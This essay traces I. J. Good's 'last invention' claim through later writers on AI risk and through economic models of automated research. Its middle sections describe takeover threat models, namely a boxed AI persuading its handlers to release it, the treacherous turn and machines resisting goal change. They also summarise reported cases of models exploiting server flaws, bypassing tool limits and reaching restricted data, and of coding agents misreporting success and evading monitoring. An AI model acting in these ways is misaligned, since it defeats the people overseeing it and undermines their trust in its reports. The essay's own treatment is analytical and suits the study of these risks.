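Solomonoff left people to decide whether to use each new technology. Machines would explain it in terms that people could follow, and if the machines couldn't, "man would be foolish indeed to use it in any way". That is a sensible rule, but if a century's worth of inventions arrived every year, and each took years to understand, people would have to leave most of them unused or give up the rule. They would also depend on the machines to explain the inventions honestly, as Good had depended on his machine to tell people how to control it.

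Moravec thought that people should regard the machines as their children and be content to see them take over. He also described a surgeon replacing a patient's brain with a simulation, one thin layer at a time, so that she wakes up as a machine able to keep up with the other machines. Calling the machines children makes the takeover sound natural, but parents are usually content because they recognise something of themselves in their children. Moravec could not promise that people would recognise themselves in the machines.

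Vinge hoped most for a partnership between people and computers. He proposed chess tournaments for mixed teams of the two, and thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks in any written intelligence test. He thought improving people this way might be easier than building a mind from scratch. He had hoped it would also be safer, but concluded that it might create "a rather sinister elite", because human beings evolved to compete. The best result he could imagine was that humans would become their own successors, and that those who stayed as they were would be treated kindly and perhaps given the appearance of being masters.

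Kurzweil expected what Vinge only hoped for, that people would put more and more computing into their own brains. He defined humanity by its urge to go beyond its limits, so he counted the enhanced people as human. Human invention would then never become obsolete, because the best inventors would always be people. Bernal had reasoned similarly in 1929. But on Kurzweil's own figures, nearly all of such a person's thinking would soon take place in the added part, and the original brain would contribute very little. Anyone who refused the additions would have the secondary role that Good had given human scientists in 1962.

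## How writers on AI risk changed the claim, 2000 to 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, was at first enthusiastic about the singularity. In 1996 he published a series of ever-shorter doublings much like Solomonoff's and predicted a singularity by 2021. In 1998, as he recalls in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he coined the term "seed AI" for a first program able to start improving itself. In 2000 he helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the reply. Within a few years he still expected an intelligence explosion, but now thought it would probably kill everyone unless somebody first worked out how to give the machine the right goals.

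Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, reached a similar view but hedged it more. Together they made Good's condition, that the machine be docile, the main subject. Writers kept using the phrase about the last invention, but its meaning changed.

### What became of Good's wording

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) listed ways in which superintelligence would differ from other technologies. The first was that it might be the last invention humans need to make. He defined superintelligence as an intellect far better than the cleverest people at nearly everything, including scientific discovery and social skills. Good had compared his machine only with individuals, but Bostrom added that a superintelligence might be better at research than all of humanity combined.

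Other writers shortened the phrase to a title. In 2012 the University of Cambridge used it to head an article about its planned Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. (CSER, as the centre is known, later named Bostrom as an adviser.) Barrat used a version for his book of 2013, and so did the makers of a podcast series about AI in 2025. Bostrom himself returned to Good's sentence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and in a TED talk the next year, transcribed in Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*

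| Year | Where | Wording | "Need"? | Proviso? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Good | "the last invention that man need ever make" | Yes | Yes |
| 2003 | Bostrom's essay | "may be the last invention humans ever need to make" | Yes | Not in the sentence, but much of the essay is about it |
| 2012 | Cambridge article | "Humanity's last invention" | No | No |
| 2013 | Barrat's book | *Our Final Invention* | No | Not in the title |
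| 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Good's own sentence | Yes | Yes |
| 2015 | TED talk | "the last invention that humanity will ever need to make" | Yes | Not in the sentence, but the second half of the talk is about it |
| 2025 | Podcast | *The Last Invention* | No | Not in the title |

Some of this is only abbreviation, since a title has no room for conditions, but dropping "need" changes the claim. People could go on inventing for pleasure after the last invention they need make, but not after their final one. Barrat's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, makes it clear that he does not expect them to stop by choice.

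People sometimes dropped the proviso even when quoting Good directly. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, an article about *Superintelligence*, prints it. But TED's speaker note for Bostrom's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015) credits *Superintelligence* with the "ominous idea" that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention man need ever make. The word "ominous" hints at a danger, but the note omits what Good said has to go right.

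In a later interview, Shah's *It's the ultimate invention*, Bostrom kept the word "need" but described the change as "a handing over of the baton", because the machine will invent far better than people can. His reason supports only the claim that people could not compete. The metaphor also implies that people would stop inventing, as a relay runner stops running after handing over the baton, but Good never said they would have to stop.

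### Why so much came to depend on docility

In the TED talk, Bostrom imagined a machine given the goal of making people smile. While the machine is weak, it does useful or amusing things because it has no better method. A superintelligent machine might take control of the world and put electrodes into people's facial muscles. The goal is the same, but the second machine is a better inventor, so it finds methods its owners never considered and therefore never ruled out.

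The promise turned into a warning mainly because to invent is to find a means to an end, and a machine that can find the means to any end can find the means to its own, including ways to stop people from interfering. Good's readers could think of inventions as things that people would receive. The more a machine surpasses people at all inventing (the second of the five conditions), the more harm it can do if it doesn't serve them (the fourth).

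A machine could be dangerous without resenting anyone. In the 2003 essay, Bostrom imagined one whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. His example is a larger version of Wiener's bottle factory. Yudkowsky argued that almost any goal would bring a machine into conflict with people, because they use matter and energy that it could use for something else, and because they might switch it off.

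Yudkowsky doubts that inspecting the machine's plans before carrying them out would work. Somebody in 1517 who saw the design for an air conditioner, he writes, could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. They could have built one and felt the cold air, so people can test some inventions that they do not understand. But such a test would miss a harmful effect that came later or somewhere else. In the talk, Bostrom mentioned a machine that hands over the blueprint for an attractive technology with a hidden side effect that the machine had planned.

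Vinge had already noticed the weakness in locking the machine up. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a machine able to communicate only by text might persuade its handlers to release it, and cited "preliminary experimental evidence". In these experiments, Yudkowsky played the machine in typed conversations with volunteers whose job was to keep him locked in, and some of them let him out. He did not publish the conversations, so the result is little more than an anecdote, though the persuader was only human.

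Bostrom did offer a reason for hope. A machine whose top goal is friendliness would not choose to give that goal up, since doing so would make friendliness less likely, just as a true friend does not want to become an enemy. If this is right, each machine in the long chain in Good's argument would try to make its successor friendly too, though it might fail, as Campbell's F-2 did at its first attempt. But by the same reasoning, the paperclip machine would resist any attempt to change its bad goal, so people would have to get the goal right before the machine became powerful.

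In 2003 Bostrom concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He expected somebody to build it sooner or later, and thought it could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons made with nanotechnology. By 2015 his emphasis had changed. He described building a superintelligence and making it safe as separate challenges, and warned that somebody might solve the first without the second. He wanted people to solve as much of the safety problem as they could in advance.

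*Superintelligence* gives a reason not to rely on tests of whether a machine is docile. A machine with its own goals might behave well while it is weak, to avoid being shut down, and stop once people could no longer shut it down. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. Tests done while the machine was weak would give the same results whether it was docile or only waiting.

The last part of *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, is about how to ensure that machines more intelligent than people use their intelligence "for good rather than ill", a demand I. J. Good had earlier made in half a sentence.

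### Chalmers's reconstruction

Most of these writers took the intelligence explosion as given and worried about its outcome. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers examined the argument for the explosion itself. In *The Singularity* (2010), he quotes Good's paragraph but ends it at "ever make", omitting the proviso. The omission doesn't weaken his argument, which is only that superintelligence will exist. Whether people would then have anything left to invent is a separate question.

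He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence, at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore exist before too long.

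"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, a far more cautious timeline than Good's or Kurzweil's. Chalmers also qualifies every step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system, human or artificial, from using its ability to create other intelligent systems.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Good had used evolution to estimate the cost of each step, but evolution cannot show that. Chalmers uses it mainly to show that human-level machine intelligence is possible, which is a safer argument, though it doesn't establish that such intelligence will arrive "before long".

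The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction, which Bowden had recommended in 1962 as a cheaper way to make brains, is not extendible, because Chalmers argues that getting better at sex does not necessarily produce more intelligent babies. Emulating brains is not extendible either, since a more exact copy of a brain is not more intelligent than the original. Programming and machine learning probably are, because people can nearly always improve a program or train it further.

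The third premise is Good's explosion, which depends on an assumption Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. But Chalmers allows that each gain might be only half the one before, in which case gains starting at 10 per cent would never total more than about 21 per cent.

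In defence of the thesis, Chalmers points out that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. But Turing also drew on a century of logic and worked with engineers, which weakens the example. An average person with the same training and colleagues might at least have contributed something. Still, Chalmers only needs the thesis to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

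Chalmers also shows that the argument does not need a single thing called intelligence. Suppose that better programmers can write still better programmers. Other abilities will then grow explosively too, but only if they rise with programming ability. Chalmers thinks such a link is more plausible for doing science than for being happy. The condition matters a good deal for the last invention, which has to be better than people at all inventing, including noticing what people need. A machine could become much better at programming and still be poor at noticing needs. Chalmers answers that a very good programmer might be able to write another program that has the missing ability.

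The remaining defeaters are either situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy, or motivational. People may decide not to build such machines, or may ban them. The machines may also decline to build successors, either because people designed them that way or because they see that a successor would not be in their interest, like the machine in Good's science fiction story that did not want to lose its job. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, but not obviously likely. When he discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not try to stop the research, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.

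Chalmers barely discusses whether human invention would become obsolete. He mentions in half a sentence, as one possible drawback of an intelligence explosion, that certain intellectual endeavours might "come to seem pointless".

### Hanson's many small contributors

Many people who worked on AI thought the worry was premature. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports that prominent researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible, partly because AI systems could "barely guide robots to open doors". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". This objection was about timing, and it has become much weaker in the eleven years since.

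Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, raised a lasting objection to the idea that one machine would pull away from everybody else. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it at length in 2008 on a blog they both wrote for. Hanson argued that technologies and economies improve mostly through many small innovations, which different people make and others copy or buy. To overtake the world, one project would have to improve itself faster than all its rivals and suppliers put together, and no firm has ever done this, however clever its staff. Hanson thought progress would be widely shared but not slow, and has argued that an economy of machine minds might double in about a month.

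If he is right, the last invention would be an economy of machines rather than a single machine. No machine in it could do all the inventing, and keeping the economy docile would require courts and contracts as well as programmers.

Yudkowsky answered mainly by comparing people with chimpanzees, which have much the same brain but have never been to the Moon. Bostrom made the same comparison in his talk, showing a photograph of Kanzi, an ape who had learned 200 symbols, beside one of the physicist Ed Witten. The two species' last common ancestor lived only about 250,000 generations ago, so the changes that separate them cannot be very complicated. On this view, a few good changes to a mind's design can be worth more than any number of small contributions.

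The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky and Bostrom want. People had modern brains for tens of thousands of years before they built a rocket, and they spent that time accumulating small contributions. Jebari and Lundborg make a related point against Bostrom in *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018). They distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with tools and other artifacts. People reached the Moon largely through techne. Still, no chimpanzee has begun to accumulate anything similar, so the changes to the brain were necessary, though far from sufficient.

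He also cited a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who discussed their moves in an online forum, guided by four experts. He concluded that adding brains that can communicate only by talking does not add much thinking. That is probably true of chess, where the players had to vote on one move at a time. Research is easier to divide, because one person can work on the spring while another works on the rubber.

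His favourite evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go in 2017 from the rules alone, without studying human games. After playing against itself for three days, it was far better than the best human players. It needed none of the small contributions that Go players had made over the centuries. But Go has fixed rules and every game has a definite winner, so the program could produce its own evidence using only computing power. Developers trained the language models that followed on an enormous amount of human writing, the work of millions of contributors, so on this point later events have supported Hanson's view more.

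### Chollet on settings and bottlenecks

François Chollet, who wrote Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks, published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. Yudkowsky criticized it passage by passage in a reply.

Chollet held that intelligence is always specific to particular tasks and settings. He argued that a human brain put into an octopus might not survive for more than a few days, and that a clever child raised in a jungle is "but a hairless ape". He supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence cannot exist, and that nobody can increase a machine's intelligence indefinitely just by tuning its brain.

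Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but denied that it matters, and used a coin to explain why. If every possible sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, then after a thousand heads in a row the next toss is still fifty-fifty, and no method of prediction can do better. But nobody lives in a world like that. An old rule due to Laplace puts the chance of heads at

(heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2)

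Laplace's rule puts the probability that the next toss is heads at 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and at 1001/1002 after a thousand heads and no tails. The rule uses no information about the coin except its past tosses, yet it does well with coins of every bias and hardly worse than guessing with a fair one. A person is more general still and can spot that a sequence alternates, which the rule cannot. Chollet's use of the theorem therefore fails, because some methods are more general than others in the actual world, even if none is best in every imaginable world.

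It doesn't refute his point about settings, that an intelligent system needs experience. Yudkowsky replied that needing some experience is different from needing a lot. If an AI could learn to use an octopus's body in three days, it would hardly matter that it had to learn. How long learning takes depends on where the experience comes from. In Go it comes from a simulator, but in medicine it comes from patients, who still take as long to recover as before.

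Chollet argued that no individual could build a machine more intelligent than people, and that only civilisation could, over a very long time, with its books, computers and institutions. He asked whether such machines could develop AI greater than themselves, and answered, "No, no more than any of us can." Yudkowsky pointed out that this assumes a single system can never get further than civilisation has, which is false for chess and Go. Chollet would have to explain why designing AI is different. He could say that chess needs no laboratory, factory or suppliers, but his unqualified "no" has become hard to defend, because by 2026 evaluators were measuring how much AI systems speed up AI research.

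Chollet's other main argument was that bottlenecks, the steps nobody can speed up, hold a system back even when other parts of it improve. Science, he wrote, already resembles a machine that improves itself, because it improves its own tools. Yet physics arguably advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than in the fifty years before, even though far more people now do research.

Yudkowsky broadly agreed that science had not sped up in recent decades. He blamed human institutions and the need for each new scientist to learn everything from the beginning, since nobody can copy knowledge between brains. Machines would escape these limits, but they would face the same difficulty as people if the cause is instead that discoveries get harder to make. Yudkowsky gave little reason for preferring his explanation. In a later philosophical critique, Thorstad argues that Good, Chalmers and Bostrom all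 assume more growth than the evidence supports.

Chollet made the general claim that such systems cannot grow exponentially, and Yudkowsky answered that the world economy does. His example fairly refutes "cannot", but an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double, which is too slow to call an explosion.

The disagreement is easiest to see in one of Yudkowsky's own guesses. He imagined AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, with computers to work on but no new experiments in physics or biology. He allowed that progress might speed up only fiftyfold, since the researchers would often be waiting for a computer to finish. If thinking and waiting happen in turn, a fiftyfold gain implies that about 2 per cent of present research time is waiting that cannot be sped up:

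1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98/1000) ≈ 48

If the share were 20 per cent, the gain would be only about fivefold. Neither man knew the share. Chollet wrote as if it were nearly 100 per cent, because he thought human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. That is hard to believe, because it implies that a thousand times more thought would achieve almost nothing.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

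In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published their case as a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title's condition is that somebody builds the machine, rather than Good's condition that it be docile, because Yudkowsky and Soares believe that nobody knows how to make it docile or will learn in time.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow modern AI rather than design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's answers score well, and nobody chooses the resulting goals or can read them. They compare this to evolution, which led people to like sweet food because sugar provides energy. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides practically no energy. A superintelligence might similarly pursue something that went along with pleasing people during training, and invent a way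 to get it without any people. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building such machines because they think the first failure would leave nobody alive to try again.

The philosopher William MacAskill, among other reviewers, thought the comparison with evolution misleading because engineers, unlike evolution, can choose what to train on, test the result, and train it again. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the book's case depends on a sudden leap from weak machines to an unstoppable one, but the book hardly argues that such a leap would happen. If abilities grow by steps, people can learn from failures that are not fatal. This is Hanson's objection, applied to safety instead of economics.

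Sucralose is a good example of training for one thing and getting another. It is a poor guide to how far the two will diverge, since most people who use it still eat ordinary food. But the critics rely on people correcting a machine's faults, which works only if people can find them. A machine that behaved well because it detected that it was being watched would pass the tests and receive no further training. The strength of the critics' reassurance therefore depends on whether people can tell a docile machine from one that only appears docile when watched.

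### How docile present models are

Nobody has a superintelligence to test. But companies now let AI models browse websites and run programs with little supervision, and some of them publish what goes wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which appeared on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic flaw in software to run commands on a server
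- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages for it

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects, and considers them much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier in the year.

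The link-shortening incident is the mildest of the four and the closest to Bostrom's argument. Claude found a way around the limits someone had put on the tool. This was a very small invention, a new means to an end, and the people in charge would have forbidden it if they had thought of it. But the end was apparently a task that people had set. Anthropic found that even in the more serious incidents, the models kept to the exercises they had been given, and in some cases they tried to stop the task. This is evidence for Wiener's worry about machines that pursue an assigned purpose too literally, rather than evidence of machines with purposes of their own.

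*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software, to find how common misbehaviour was, which cannot be learned from a list of incidents that a company chose to publish. About 2 per cent of the sessions contained a severe case of the agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2 per cent a severe case of it evading monitoring, or roughly 170 sessions for each. An employer might tolerate a programmer who was honest 98 per cent of the time, but would not rely on his advice about how to control him.

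Safety tests can also misrepresent how models behave in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests, which therefore made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially improved its results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. Underrating a model's safety is less dangerous than overrating it, but a test could overrate a model that correctly guesses the test's purpose.

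Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded to its own findings by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company could do that because nobody outside it depended on those tests. Bostrom, by contrast, had in mind systems that people could no longer do without when he asked his TED audience in 2015 where the off switch to the Internet was.

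## What economists found when they modelled machine research, 2015 to 2026

Yudkowsky and Chollet disagreed about why science had not sped up even though far more people were doing it. Economists had been studying the same problem since the 1990s, because new ideas keep rich economies growing, and they had an equation for it. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus reviewed the prospects for a singularity, and others soon replaced the researchers in the equation with machines.

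### The ideas production function

Charles Jones, now at Stanford, gave the equation its usual form in 1995. It relates the flow of new ideas to research effort and to the stock of ideas that people have already found:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas, measured in practice by something the ideas achieve, such as how many transistors fit on a chip. R is research effort, and δ only sets the units. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1, and twice as many of them make less than twice the progress. β describes how much harder ideas become to find as they accumulate. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

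growth of A = δ · R^λ ÷ A^β

When β is zero, a fixed number of researchers keeps A growing at a fixed percentage forever, as in Solomonoff's equation for computers. When β is above zero, growth slows unless research effort keeps rising. When growth is steady, each doubling of effort brings λ/β doublings of A. That ratio is called the returns to research and is usually written r.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that each researcher's productivity falls by about 6.8 per cent a year, so the number of researchers has to double roughly every ten years to keep up the pace. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in every industry, product and firm they looked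 at.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the study, questions the use of constant percentage growth as the measure of progress. It points out that chips have become about 32 million times as dense since 1970, so the next doubling has to add 32 million times as much density as the one that started from the 1970 level. Measured in transistors, each researcher now achieves more than a million times as much as before. The comment is right that constant percentage growth is a convention, and nobody should be surprised when an industry needs more people to keep it up.

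Chip density doubled about every two years while research effort doubled about every ten. Each doubling of effort therefore brought about five doublings of density, an r of about 5, even though ideas were getting harder to find. For the economy as a whole, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, take values from the same study that imply an r of only one third.

### When machines supply the effort

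In 2017 Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, divided research into a large number of tasks, all of them necessary, and let machines take over a share. What happens to growth depends on how the share changes:

- If machines take over some tasks and then stop, research gets a single boost. In the usual case, where ideas get harder to find, the long-run growth rate stays where it was, because people still limit the pace.
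- If machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth is permanently faster but steady. At 5 per cent a year, people would be doing less than 8 per cent of the tasks after fifty years, with about thirteen times as many researchers on each.
- If machines take over every task, research effort grows with whatever the machines produce, and growth can explode.

Aghion and colleagues distinguish an explosion in which the growth rate rises without limit from one in which output becomes infinite on a definite date. An explosion can arise in the simplest case, where machines do all the research and doubling A doubles the amount they can do. R is then proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If r is exactly 1, growth is steady, and if it is below 1,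 progress slows but never stops.

When r is above 1, the infinity comes after 1 ÷ ((λ−β) × g) years, where g is the growth rate at the start. If growth starts at 10 per cent a year and λ−β is 0.2, that takes fifty years. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow therefore requires r to be above 1, and well above 1 if the explosion is to come quickly.

An r of one third does not rule out explosive growth in the whole economy, because extra output can also pay for more machines. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) added this feedback to their model, and also let advances in each field of research help the others. In a simple simulation, a singularity arrives within six years when machines do all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. They found that bottlenecks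 do not prevent this if machines take over tasks fast enough.

Aghion and colleagues were more doubtful, even about machines that could do every task. If ideas get harder to find because each generation has more to learn, a machine that can absorb the whole literature would avoid this problem, as Yudkowsky expected. But if ideas get harder to find because researchers have already taken the easy ones, like fish from a pond, better researchers would not help much, because AI "would not change what is in the pond". Output per researcher would fall in either case, so we cannot tell from the chip figures which explanation is right.

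Natural laws can also hold back economic growth, which depends on things that are essential and hard to improve. Computers calculate about 100 billion times as fast as they did in the Second World War, but this has not visibly sped up growth. Power stations have improved only modestly, because thermodynamics limits how much work they can get from heat.

Aghion and colleagues describe one way machines could even slow invention down. Suppose an invention takes two steps, and only people can do the second. If machines make the first step almost instantaneous, each new product displaces the previous one before that one has earned much. Nobody has a reason to pay for the human step, so people stop inventing while they are still needed.

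### Nine months of thought and one of experiment

Suppose a project takes ten months, nine for thinking and then one for an experiment. A machine that thinks ten times as fast would finish in 1.9 months, and one that thinks a hundred times as fast would finish in 1.09. Even if thinking took no time, the experiment would still take a month, so faster thinking can make the project at most ten times as fast.

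The limit holds only as long as the experiment stays the same. A better thinker might design one that takes two weeks, which would make the gain twentyfold. It could also think about a hundred projects at once, though it would need a hundred laboratories to carry them out. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) names three things that decide how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

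All three vary widely from field to field. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) splits drug discovery into choosing a disease target, choosing a mechanism, and finding a molecule among about 10⁶⁰ candidates. AI performs best at finding molecules, where the search is enormous and the goal is clear. The work of inventing Anderson's wiper would divide in much the same way, and the drawing would be the easy part for a machine.

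Economists call the steps that hold up the rest weak links. Jones and Tonetti have a formula for what happens when machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of all costs, while everything else stays as it was:

gain = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far doing more of one task can make up for doing less of another. When σ is zero, it can't do so at all. When σ is 1 or above, infinite productivity at any task makes output infinite. Steps done in sequence, as in the ten-month project, correspond to a σ of one half. With s at 0.9, the formula then gives the same tenfold gain.

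| σ | Software, 2% of the economy | Thinking work, a third of the economy | Nine months of thought in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 times | 1.14 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 1,000 times |

Much of the disagreement about AI and growth depends on the value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At that value, if machines became infinitely good at 95 per cent of tasks but could never do the other 5 per cent, output would rise less than fourfold. With σ at 0.75, it would rise eight-thousandfold.

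They estimate that American business would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth since 1950 if no machine had taken over a new task after that year. But if AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than on the old trend. They also modelled a scenario in which machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Income then becomes infinite in about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. A simplified version of the model, with one equation instead of two, reaches infinite income in 23 years, compared with about 40 in the full simulation.

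These forecasts depend on knowing which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. No record of this existed, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT for one, and they call the measurement "heroic". The past may also be a poor guide. Engineers had to build separate machines for threshing, spot-welding and adding up accounts, but a machine that can learn the next task by itself might remove weak links much faster, which is roughly what optimists expect. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take weak links.

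Charles Jones is himself no sceptic about the technology. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he expects AI to be probably the most transformative technology of the modern era, with only a modest effect on growth in the medium term. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) he observes that computers invert matrices at lightning speed, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This was also Roal's job in Campbell's story. It may not last, since AI systems sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

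### Working beside a better inventor

A person can still be worth employing when a machine is better at every part of inventing. This follows from comparative advantage, the principle by which a country gains from trade even with a neighbour that makes everything more cheaply. Suppose each invention needs one design and one judgement about whether anybody would want it.

| | Designs in an hour | Judgements in an hour |
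|---|---|---|
| Machine | 60 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

In an hour, the machine working alone finishes 15 inventions, spending 15 minutes on designs and 45 on judging them. With an hour of the person's help, the two finish 15.25 if she designs and 16.5 if she judges, because her judging lets the machine move some of its time to designing, where its lead over her is greatest. Her hour of judging therefore adds 1.5 inventions, as many as six more minutes of the machine's time would add. A firm should employ her as long as her hour costs less than those six minutes.

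If the machine costs $300 an hour, her work is worth up to $30 an hour. If the price of computing falls by 90%, her work is worth up to $3 an hour, even though she works as well as before. If she will not work for less than $15 an hour, because she can earn that elsewhere or cannot live on less, the firm stops employing her once the machine costs less than $150 an hour. Comparative advantage guarantees that she is worth hiring at some wage, but that wage may be too low for anyone to live on.

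Scarce computing usually protects her, since a firm that cannot buy another hour of machine time has to get its judgements from people. But it can also make her a burden if she needs the machine to run her tests, or if it has to explain the designs to her and check her answers, because the machine could spend that time inventing. Once this takes more than six minutes of machine time for each hour she works, the firm does better without her, even if she works for nothing. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the hope that a superintelligence would trade with people as people might trade with ants. Ants could do some jobs for people, such as cleaning out narrow pipes, but explaining the job to them would take longer than doing it.

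Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, modelled what happens when machines can do all economically valuable work and computing keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, which growth requires, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages settle at the value of the computing that would replace the worker, which is six minutes of machine time in the example, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. With a thousand machines, the woman in the example still has a job and adds one and a half inventions an hour, but the machines finish 15,000, so her absence would barely change the total.

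Her pay might still buy a good life. When computing gets ten times cheaper, so do the inventions, and $3 buys as many of them as $30 did before, but not necessarily as much food or land. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed models in which machines do essentially all work, conclude that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are.

Restrepo assumes that machines can already do everything, and Jones and Tonetti mostly study how long that will take, so their results conflict less than their titles suggest. Economists do disagree about the near future, and Agrawal, McHale and Oettl describe the profession as far from a consensus. Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over the next decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his figures and estimated 0.7 percentage points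 a year.

### Whether software can feed itself

Factories for better chips take years to build, but a company can use better software almost immediately. Eth and Davidson (2025) asked in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* whether software improvements alone could sustain an explosion if AI systems did all the research with no added chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many machine researchers. This is the simple case described above, so the loop speeds up if r for AI software is above 1.

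Eth and Davidson concluded that it could well be. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) listed their range alongside his own estimate and those of other researchers, including Ho and Whitfill, Erdil and colleagues, and Davidson and Houlden (*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*). The last column of the table shows what each central estimate would imply if machines did all the research, never duplicated each other's work and met no other obstacle.

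| Estimate | Based on | r | Range | Each doubling takes, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1 to 4 | – |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 72% as long |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 87% as long |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 89% as long |
| Tadepalli | AI models on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 96% as long |
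| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 115% as long |

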